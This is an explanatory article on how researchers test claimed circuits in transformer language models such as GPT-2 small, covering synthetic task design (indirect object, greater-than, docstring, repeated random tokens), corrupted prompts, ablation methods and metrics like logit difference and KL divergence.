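# How claimed circuits in transformers are tested with synthetic tasks

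## What a circuit is and what it means to test one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Mechanistic interpretability studies how the numbers inside such a network produce its behaviour. One of the field's main products is the *circuit*, a small part of a network that researchers claim produces one particular behaviour. To test such a claim, researchers usually run the network on artificial inputs that call for the behaviour, interfere with the network's internal computation, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

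Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an English speaker would continue with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and set out to find the parts of GPT-2 small that carry it out. The model gave a higher probability to the correct name than to the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, so the behaviour is regular enough to study.

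### From tokens to a prediction

The model works on *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. In the example each name is a single token. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. From then on every position in the text has its own running vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer of the model computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ for the stream midway through that layer, once attention has made its addition:

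$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Because this rule applies at every layer, the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers wrote. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which the layers use to pass information to one another and which does no processing itself. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, complicates the sum slightly, but researchers usually absorb most of it into the neighbouring weights.

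*Attention* moves information from one position to another. An attention layer consists of several *heads* that work side by side. GPT-2 small has twelve layers of twelve heads, 144 in all. At each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It then does two things:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

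Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A head *attends* to "Mary" from the last word, "to", when the weight $A_{ij}$ between those two positions is large. The left-hand formula determines which positions the head reads from, and the right-hand one determines what it copies from them and in what form it writes the copy into the stream. Different weight matrices govern these two operations, which Elhage and colleagues treat as separable.

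An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at a position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the same position.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or *logit*, for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, giving a token with logit $z_t$ the probability $e^{z_t} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since $e^{3.56} \approx 35$.

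### The model as a graph

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can draw the model as a graph. Each component (a head, an MLP layer, the embedding or the final output) is a *node*, and an *edge* carries one node's output to another node's input. Edges can skip layers, so a head in the tenth layer directly receives the output of a head in the first layer, along with everything added in between.

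The number of edges grows quickly. A head in the second layer can receive the embedding and the outputs of twelve heads and one MLP layer. Each of these fourteen senders can affect the head's query, key or value separately, so 42 edges run into the head. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges when counted this way. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which presents an algorithm that searches this graph for circuits, gives the figure as 32,000.

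A circuit is a subgraph of these nodes and edges that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. The rest of the model is the circuit's *complement*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, add the formal condition that the subgraph must contain at least one path from input to output. Published circuits tend to be small. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the Mary-and-John task has 26 heads and makes up 1.1% of the available nodes, counting a head at each token position as a separate node. For another task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, Conmy and colleagues' algorithm kept 68 of the 32,000 edges.

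Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. A node can be a whole layer, a head, a head at one position or a single neuron. Each node in the drawing has to match something in the program, and researchers can get this wrong. GPT-2's code joins the outputs of all twelve heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, which gives the same result as adding up the heads one by one. After that multiplication, no slice of the result belongs to any single head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that tried to remove heads by zeroing such slices. Its ranking of the heads by importance had almost no correlation with the correct one (0.057), and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

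The term "circuit" comes from research on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied a vision network called InceptionV1 and described circuits whose nodes were features, such as a curve at a certain angle, and whose edges were the weights between them. They already used artificial inputs, drawing curves at many orientations to check that each supposed curve detector responded only near its own angle. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues extended the approach to very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLP layers. In 2022 Wang and colleagues published the first circuit that traced a natural-language task through a real language model from input to output. The meaning of the term has widened over time. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that a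 circuit's nodes were once features and are now often whole components such as attention heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also distinguish circuits for a task from circuits for a single prompt, which are a more recent line of work. Tests with synthetic tasks concern circuits for a task, where a set of prompts defines the behaviour.

### Where, what, and on which inputs

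To claim that some parts of a model form a circuit is to claim that they produce a particular behaviour on particular inputs, and that the rest of the model does not matter for that behaviour. It is easy to show that some head has some effect on the choice between "Mary" and "John". The claim that everything outside a list of 26 heads is dispensable for that choice is stronger and much easier to refute. The different parts of a circuit claim also need different evidence.

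One claim is about location. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, and states that this leaves open what those parts compute. If disabling everything outside the circuit leaves the behaviour intact, that supports only a claim about location.

What each part computes is a separate question. Wang and colleagues called three heads near the end of the model Name Movers because they believed these heads attend to a name and copy it into the prediction. To support this outside the task itself, they took the vector for a name early in the model, passed it through the matrices that govern what the head copies, and looked at which tokens ranked highest. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for the three heads, compared with less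 than 20% for an average head.

Huang's experiment shows that finding the heads a task depends on does not establish what those heads do. Huang tested GPT-2 small on sequences of four random words followed by the first three again, so that the right continuation was the fourth word, and removed one head at a time. For the five most important heads, removal lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies the probability by about two thirds. Removing randomly drawn heads lowered it by only 0.029. The five heads therefore matter for this task, and the effect held on examples that Huang had not used to pick them. But four of the five are in the first two layers, and removing the heads also hurt the model on arithmetic questions. Huang could not establish that removal reliably hurt copying more than arithmetic, with a p-value of 0.078 in the first comparison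 and 0.274 in a larger rerun. The heads may do something that the model needs for almost any text. Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (another program can read the information off the component), intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Huang places this result at the third level, intervention effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues include the dataset in the definition of a behaviour, because an account that is accurate on one dataset will not in general be accurate on another. For example, the Mary-and-John circuit includes two induction heads. Heads of this type were first described as continuing repeated sequences: after "A B … A" they raise the probability of "B". In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the output of these two heads instead signals the position of the first "John", so someone who had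 studied them only on repeated sequences would have misdescribed their role here.

### Why attention patterns do not settle it

Attention weights are easy to plot. At the final "to", Name Mover heads put an average weight of 0.59 on the correct name, so a plot of one looks like an explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how early transformer researchers found heads that link a verb to its object or a pronoun to its noun and treated such plots as explanations.

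Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. They took trained models, shuffled the attention weights or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and found alternatives that barely changed the predictions. They argued that if very different attention patterns give the same answer, one cannot conclude that the model gave its answer because of where it attended. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that an explanation does not have to be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace's evidence also came mainly from recurrent networks, an older design, and they saw closer agreement between attention and other measures of importance in models without recurrence. Their experiments alone would therefore be a weak reason to distrust attention plots in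 a transformer.

A stronger reason is that separate formulas describe where a head attends and what it writes, and the pattern $A_{ij}$ shows only where it attends. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, which they called Negative Name Movers, that attend to names just as the Name Movers do but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The two types look alike on an attention plot, although only the Name Movers raise the probability of "Mary".

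Wang and colleagues also inspected what a head writes. But this doesn't show whether later parts of the model use that output, or whether the prediction would have been the same without it. To find out, the researcher has to change the head's output and run the model again.

### The four parts of a test

Every such experiment needs a set of inputs, a metric, an intervention and a comparison. Wang and colleagues chose these for the running example as follows.

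1. **Inputs.** Sentences built like the one about Mary and John, with the names, places and objects varied, and alongside them matched sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name repeats and so none is the right answer.
2. **Metric.** The logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one.
3. **Intervention.** Replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences. The average still carries the information that a name belongs in a certain place, but no longer which name, or which one came twice.
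4. **Comparison.** Set the metric for this crippled model beside the metric for the intact one. The intact model scored 3.56 and the circuit alone reached 87% of that.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the same skeleton a general form. A hypothesis $H$ consists of a graph $G$, a set of nodes said to be important, a measure of dissimilarity $\delta$ and a distribution $D$ over pairs of prompts: a clean prompt $x_r$ that calls for the behaviour and a corrupted prompt $x_c$. Let $G(x_r)$ be the model's normal output, and $G_H(x_r, x_c)$ its output on the clean prompt when every supposedly unimportant node takes the value it had on the corrupted one. The average unexplained effect is then

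$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r,\,x_c)\sim D}\big[\,\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big]$$

The hypothesis predicts that the unexplained effect is zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that a researcher who requires exactly zero on every prompt must either count nearly all nodes as important or severely restrict the inputs. In practice, test results are a matter of degree, and the researcher has to decide how much unexplained effect to tolerate.

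Researchers can also disable the circuit and leave the complement alone, which tests whether the circuit is necessary for the behaviour. Disabling the complement tests whether the circuit is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which normally contribute little, took over the copying. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once. They also note that the field has no standard way to evaluate circuits, so a score such as 87% is hard to interpret without the inputs, the metric and the intervention that produced it.

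## Building the test inputs: templates, altered copies and random tokens

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a task as a pair $\tau = (\mathcal{D}, s)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is a dataset of prompts, each with information about the right answer, and $s$ is a score that rates the model's logits on each prompt. The dataset is used only to elicit something the model already does, not to train the model.

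Most researchers generate prompts by rule, because ordinary text calls for many abilities at once. A vaguely defined behaviour involves a mix of circuits, which Conmy and colleagues expect to be harder to interpret than a single one. Researchers usually also make an altered copy of each prompt, the *corrupted prompt*, which lacks the information that determines the answer.

### The indirect object task

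Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen sentence templates with slots for two names and usually for a place and an object. One template produces sentences such as "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the school. John gave it to". A program fills the name slots at random from a list of 100 English first names, and the other slots from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every filler is a single token, so sentences from the same template have the same length, and the template's fixed words fall at the same positions. Averaging a head's output at a given position over many sentences makes sense only if the sentences are aligned in this way.

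Each template comes in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the name that is the right answer and B is the name that occurs twice. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is ABBA, counting the missing last word. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA and has the same answer. A head that always copied the first name would be right every time if all the sentences were ABBA, but only half the time if the two orders were equally common. The fifteen templates, two orders and 9,900 ordered pairs of names give 297,000 sentences even before the places and objects vary.

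For the corrupted set, Wang and colleagues filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Laura gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but nothing in the sentence rules out Anna or Paul.

They chose not to average over the original sentences when switching off the heads outside the circuit, because every one of those sentences repeats a name. The average would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which the circuit depends on. They also averaged within one template at a time, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

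Other alterations remove other information. Wang and colleagues wanted to know what four heads in the middle of the circuit, the S-Inhibition heads, pass on to the Name Movers. These four heads steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. They could do so by signalling which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the place where the first "John" stands). Take the ABBA sentence about Mary and John as the original:

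- Replacing both names with new ones, in the same pattern, changes the repeated name but leaves the repetition in the same place.
- Swapping the first two names keeps "John" as the repeated name but moves its first occurrence.
- Making Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to") changes both.

Combining these changes gives six versions, counting the unaltered one. The researchers ran the model on each version, recorded the four heads' output, inserted it into a run on the original sentence and measured the logit difference.

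| Repeated name in the copy | First occurrence in the original place | First occurrence moved |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random new name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The logit difference in these results is roughly $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is 1 if the position is the original one and −1 if it has moved, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows from top to bottom. Wang and colleagues report that the mean error of this approximation is 7% of the unaltered value. Position therefore has more than twice as much effect as the identity of the name. The three-name sentences could not have shown this, because they remove both signals at once.

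### Years and docstrings

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) built a task with many right answers. Their template is "The <noun> lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX", where XX, the first two digits of the year, ranges from 11 to 17 and YY, the last two digits of the start year, ranges from 02 to 98. The noun is one of 120 that can have a duration, such as "war" or "pilgrimage", which they found using FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any two-digit number above 32 is right.

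In the corrupted copy the start year ends in 01, so 1732 becomes 1701. The noun, the century and the grammar stay the same, and only the lower limit changes. Unlike the three-name sentences, this copy still poses the original task, but almost any year is right. A component that normally makes years above 32 more likely will make all years above 01 more likely when the model runs on the copy. Inserting that output into a run on the original prompt pushes the model towards wrong answers such as 15.

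Hanna and colleagues left out every year that GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, keeps as a single token. The tokenizer keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones. The string "1700" is always one token, so the token "17" followed by the token "00" never appeared in GPT-2's training data. Hanna and colleagues also excluded the highest and lowest remaining year of each century as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. Shi and colleagues illustrate corruption with a prompt that ends in "19" and describes a war that began in 1973, which becomes 1901 in the copy. According to Hanna and colleagues, years in the 20th century are single tokens in GPT-2, so their rule against single-token years would have excluded that example.

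The docstring task comes from computer code. A docstring is a description inside a Python function, and one common convention gives each of the function's arguments a line beginning with `:param`. The model under test is a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on English and Python. A prompt looks like this:

```
def f(self, lake, horn, city, coat, gate, wind):
    """bread window sample

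    :param city: river paper
    :param coat: stone garden
    :param
```

The right continuation is `gate`, the argument that follows `coat` in the first line. In an earlier version of the task, the docstring began with the first argument, so a model could find the answer in at least three ways. It could look up the last described argument and take the next one, count the lines, or rule out the names already used and prefer the earliest of the rest. The task's designers added surplus arguments so that these methods would give different answers. In the prompt above, counting lines gives `city` (the third argument after `self`), and ruling out used names gives `lake`. The added arguments lowered the model's accuracy from about 75% to 56%.

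The designers made three kinds of altered copy by replacing certain arguments with random words. The first kind replaces the answer in the function's first line, the second replaces the arguments before the answer in that line, and the third replaces those same arguments in the docstring. Each kind breaks a different link between the definition and the docstring, which shows where the model uses that link.

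The replacement words have to be ones the model treats alike. At one point the designers replaced `param` with `arg` and got confusing results, because the model handles `param` in a special way. Conmy and colleagues compared three algorithms that search for circuits automatically and found that they too were very sensitive to the choice of corrupted inputs.

### Random tokens, repeated

The prompts so far all resemble something a person might write, but researchers who study induction heads often use a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. A model can't predict the first copy, but it can predict the second by looking back at the first, because each token follows the same token as before. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use such sequences to define induction heads, and require that a head also attends to the token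 it copies.

Repeated sequences of random tokens distinguish induction heads from heads that only resemble them on ordinary text. On ordinary text, a head might attend to any earlier word that would plausibly fit next, whether or not that word had followed the current one before. It would often pick the same word as an induction head. In a random sequence, no token fits better than another, so a head can find the right one only through the repetition.

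With real text, it can be hard to tell whether a model copied an answer from the prompt or learned it in training. In one of Conmy and colleagues' example prompts, the model should continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". It could copy the ending from the first surname, but if the name appeared often in its training data, it could complete "Durs" without using the earlier surname.

These sequences differ in which tokens they use and how often they repeat them. Wang and colleagues drew 100 tokens uniformly from GPT-2's whole vocabulary and doubled the sequence. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start-of-text marker. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Li, Benna and colleagues shuffled the 100 most common English tokens and used the shuffled list twice.

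Drawing 100 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of about 50,000 can produce accidental repeats. The 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/50,000. The expected number of matches is about 0.1, so roughly one sequence in ten contains some token twice before the intended repetition begins. That token then has two earlier successors, and "copy what came next" no longer has a single answer. A shuffled list avoids accidental repeats, but it consists of words that often occur in particular combinations in English. Li and colleagues used random tokens partly to avoid the influence of normal token statistics, yet any given pair, such as "of the", appears in one shuffle in a hundred, and English has many such pairs.

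### Three kinds of independence from the training text

A test with artificial inputs can be independent of the model's training text in three ways: the tester may not need access to that text, the answer may be impossible to guess from word frequencies or familiar phrases, or the same test may work on models trained on different text. The tasks differ in all three respects.

| Task | Can a tester build it without the training text? | Can word statistics give the answer? | Does it work on models trained on other text? |
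|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Yes | Not on average | If the fillers are single tokens and the model does the task |
| Greater-than | Yes | Partly | Only if the tokenizer splits years after the century |
| Docstring | Yes, once the behaviour is known | Hardly | Only if the model has learned from code |
| Repeated random tokens | Yes | Almost never | On most language models |

A tester can write all four kinds of prompt without the model's training text. This matters for GPT-2 because OpenAI never released the text it was trained on, so outsiders could not run a test that needed it. Finding a behaviour worth testing can still require a dataset. The designers of the docstring task found theirs by scanning a dataset of code for places where a four-layer model did much better than a three-layer one.

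Olsson and colleagues used random tokens for two of their three measurements of attention heads, but they measured attention to the previous token on text from the training distribution. Wang and colleagues later measured the same property on random tokens, so natural text was not necessary. Li and colleagues identified the most common tokens from the model's last layer, where those tokens have the largest biases. They did not need a corpus to make this list, although it still reflects the text the model was trained on.

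Some names occur more often than others in the training text, and GPT-2 may be biased towards some of them. Filling the templates with random names cancels this bias on average. Suppose the bias raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by $b$ in every sentence, and the sentence itself adds $s$ in favour of the right name. The logit difference between the right and wrong names is then $s + b$ when Mary is right and $s - b$ when John is right. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is $s$. The bias remains on any single prompt, so it can skew a result based on only a few sentences.

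The greater-than task has no such balance, because late years are right more often than early ones. A model that always answered "99" would never be wrong, even without reading the start year, and Hanna and colleagues added a second metric partly to catch this. The training text probably also affects the answers. GPT-2 gives less probability to years more than 15 to 20 after the start year, although they are just as correct. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the model has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last.

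Random fillers can prevent a model from recalling a particular answer, but the rule it applies still comes from its training. In the docstring task, the argument names are random words, so their frequency is little help in predicting which comes next. The model still depends on having seen the format in code to do the task at all. Similarly, the indirect object task relies on GPT-2 having learned from text that the person who gives something is rarely the one who receives it.

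Repeated random tokens are the easiest test inputs to reuse across models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models. They had trained most of the small ones on a mixture of web pages, books and code, and others on internet books alone, but they could measure the heads in both groups the same way. Li and colleagues applied their analysis to twelve models, including GPT-2, several from the Pythia family, and one each from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families.

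Even here, the model must be able to do the task, and its training text affects whether it can. Tom Lieberum argued in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper that the context length a model needs before it forms induction heads depends on the data, because induction is more useful on some datasets than on others.

The template tasks are harder to reuse on other models. The greater-than prompts need a new design if a tokenizer splits years into single digits or keeps them whole. The indirect object prompts need names that are single tokens in the new model's vocabulary, which favours names that were common in the text used to build the tokenizer. Wang and colleagues tried the indirect object task on GPT-2 medium, which is larger than GPT-2 small. They again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of these heads attend to the two names.

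Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on only a symbolic version of the task. One layer with two heads was enough, whereas the circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, so the task alone evidently does not determine the circuit. GPT-2 small learned to identify indirect objects while learning to predict all kinds of other text, which may explain much of its circuit's size. A tester can use the same prompts on a new model but should expect a different circuit.

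### Templates as a corpus of their own

A researcher who avoids the training text still has to choose inputs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) was an early warning of how much an explanation can depend on that choice. The researchers looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018.

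The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, while those from a collection of novels described characters handling objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had looked at only one of these collections would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron responds to.

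The researchers then had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences from four collections, without telling them which sets were top sentences and which were random. For 80% of the neurons, both annotators of a set found a pattern in the top sentences, compared with 14% for random sets. Yet a neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space, which would not be expected to have any particular meaning, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

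Counting single words gave a similar result. Within one collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons track the same thing across collections, but a single collection is not enough to identify them.

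Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute part of the illusion to the collections. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their study examines what neurons respond to and, unlike a circuit test, does not intervene in the model's computation. But a circuit test also covers only the prompts it uses, and a template task covers a much narrower range of language than Quora or Wikipedia.

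Wang and colleagues generate 297,000 combinations by filling thirty sentence frames with names. In every combination, the names are English first names, the right name occurs once before the blank, and the other name occurs twice. The test could not distinguish a head that relied on any of these regularities from one that followed the general rule. Some of the regularities affect GPT-2 small's accuracy, since it makes many more mistakes when an added sentence repeats the right name. Adding more names would not reveal this, because the new sentences would share the same regularities.

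Later work has found the same problem in other settings. For example, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of a model can mislead researchers about how the original generalises.

One head in the docstring circuit behaves like an induction head at the last `:param`, and in the function's first line it attends to the tokens just before the current one. Researchers later sorted about five million rows of its attention patterns, from 5,000 prompts drawn from the model's training distribution, and found many more behaviours. The two original descriptions were accurate for the docstring prompts, but those prompts triggered only a small part of what the head does.

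## Measuring the behaviour: logit difference and other metrics

For each prompt, the model outputs about 50,000 logits. To test a circuit, researchers reduce these to a single number that rises and falls with the behaviour. They can use several metrics for this, and the choice affects which components look important.

### Logit difference

For the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues mainly used the *logit difference*, $z_a - z_b$, where $z_a$ is the right name's logit and $z_b$ the repeated name's. Softmax divides by the same sum for every token, so the sum drops out of the ratio of two probabilities:

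$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \log\frac{e^{z_a}/\sum_u e^{z_u}}{e^{z_b}/\sum_u e^{z_u}} = z_a - z_b$$

The logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A value of zero means even odds, and a negative value means the model prefers the wrong name. If a component adds the same amount $c$ to both logits, $z_a$ and $z_b$, the difference stays the same, since $(z_a + c) - (z_b + c) = z_a - z_b$.

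This cancellation helps isolate the task. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a head that raises the logits of all names. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John, so the logit difference excludes its effect.

The metric also suits the residual stream, because the stream is a sum of component outputs. Let $o_c$ be what component $c$ writes at the last position, and let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the unembedding vectors of the two answers. Apart from layer normalisation,

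$$z_a - z_b = \sum_c (w_a - w_b)\cdot o_c$$

The logit difference is thus the sum of the components' direct contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that this makes logits a natural unit for transformers. A component can easily add 1 to the logit difference, but it cannot easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 30% to 76%, but from 99% only to 99.9%. Measured by probability, a head that always adds 2 would look important in the first case and negligible in the second.

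The cancellation also hides how much probability the two names get together. GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of 49%. At odds of 35 to 1, the wrong name gets between 1% and 2%, so about half the probability goes to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on this task, far below the 99.3% of sentences in which the right name beats the repeated one. Such a gap is expected if accuracy requires the right name to beat every other token and a third token, such as "the", sometimes wins. A component that lowered both names' logits by 5 would cut the probability of "Mary" from 49% to less than 1% without changing the logit difference.

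Heimersheim and Nanda warn of false positives too. A corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer, for example by moving the logit difference from 3.56 to −3.56. If an intervention then damages the model so badly that it gives all tokens similar logits, the difference rises to about zero, halfway back to normal, although the intervention has restored nothing. They recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the right one improved or the wrong one got worse.

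### Probability difference, log probability and accuracy

A logit difference compares one right answer with one wrong one, but the greater-than task has many right and many wrong years. Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who designed the task, added up probabilities instead. For a start year ending in $YY$, their *probability difference* is

$$\sum_{y > YY} p(y) \;-\; \sum_{y \le YY} p(y)$$

The probability difference runs from −1, when all the probability is on wrong years, to 1, when all of it is on right ones. On a sample of 100 prompts, Conmy and colleagues measured 84% for GPT-2 small and 72% for the published circuit. Unlike the logit difference, this metric falls if the model stops predicting years. Its drawback is that probabilities respond unevenly to changes in the logits.

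For induction prompts, such as the one about the Dursleys, Conmy and colleagues list the negative *log probability* of the right token. This metric needs no wrong answer, which is convenient because a repeated sequence has no single natural rival to the right continuation. The log probability is

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The log probability of the right token depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary, so it can rise either because the right token's logit rose or because other tokens' logits fell. It also cannot exceed zero, so once the right token's probability is close to 1, the metric hardly changes even if that token's logit lead grows much larger.

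*Accuracy* is the share of prompts the model gets right. It is easy to understand, but it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold. An intervention that reduced the logit difference from 3.56 to 0.5 on every prompt would cut the odds from 35 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, yet the model would still favour the right name over the wrong one every time. If a second intervention removed another 0.6, accuracy by this measure would fall from 100% to zero, so it would register only the smaller of the two effects. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues for the same reason that the fractional drop in logit difference is a better measure of an intervention than the share of predictions it flips. Heimersheim and Nanda accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit, where the tester may only want to know whether the circuit gets the answer right.

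### KL divergence from the full model

All these metrics measure success at a task. *KL divergence* instead measures how far the circuit's whole distribution over next tokens is from the full model's. If $P$ is the full model's distribution and $Q$ the circuit's, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 49%, "John" 1.4% and a third token the rest, while the circuit gives them 90%, 2.6% and 7.4%. The odds between the names are about 35 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is nearly the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.64.

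Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence in their automated search, which tries removing each edge in turn and leaves it out if the divergence rises by less than a set threshold. KL divergence doesn't require anyone to label right and wrong answers, so the same search works for any next-token prediction task. They also found it the most robust choice across their tasks. A search that maximises a task metric can find a subgraph that does the task much more strongly than the full model, and so doesn't describe the model accurately. On the indirect object task, some small subgraphs reached logit differences above 15.

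To compare metrics, Conmy and colleagues scored how well each search recovered the edges of circuits that other researchers had found by hand, with 1 as a perfect score. The table gives results for their edge-by-edge search and for an older method, which ranks components by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each would affect the metric. Both methods used activations from corrupted prompts.

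| Task | Edge search, KL | Edge search, task metric | Gradient ranking, KL | Gradient ranking, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.805 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Whether KL is the better metric depends on the search method. It did far better for the edge search on two of the three tasks, but slightly worse for the gradient ranking on all three. Conmy and colleagues report that the docstring task was the exception, where the edge search did better with the task's own metric. In these scores, the two metrics perform nearly the same on that task, and the task metric scores higher only when the search replaces activations with zeros (0.929 against 0.906).

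The docstring circuits give a better reason for caution. One search using KL divergence returned a 34-edge circuit with an average logit difference of −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured a wrong argument. A search using logit difference returned a 98-edge circuit that reached 0.32. The larger circuit also had the lower KL divergence (0.67 against 1.2), so the smaller circuit's size probably explains part of its failure. Still, a tester who saw only the divergence of 1.2 would not know that the smaller circuit could no longer do the task.

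In principle, KL should help find components that work against the right answer, such as the two Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Removing them makes the model more confident than it should be, which increases both the divergence and the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues' search never found these heads when it maximised logit difference. With KL, it found them only at a threshold so low that it also kept many heads outside the published circuit, with 443 edges in total. Heimersheim and Nanda note that KL also tracks variation in the output unrelated to the task.

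### How the metric changes what researchers find

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such choices matter in *activation patching*, which replaces an activation with one from a run on another prompt. They saved the model's activations on a clean prompt, ran it on a corrupted prompt, and then repeated the corrupted run with one component's clean activation put back. The more this restores the right answer, the more important the component seems to be.

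"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One swaps key words for similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". The other adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. For each method, the paper measures how far patching restores the model's original output, using probability, logit difference and KL divergence.

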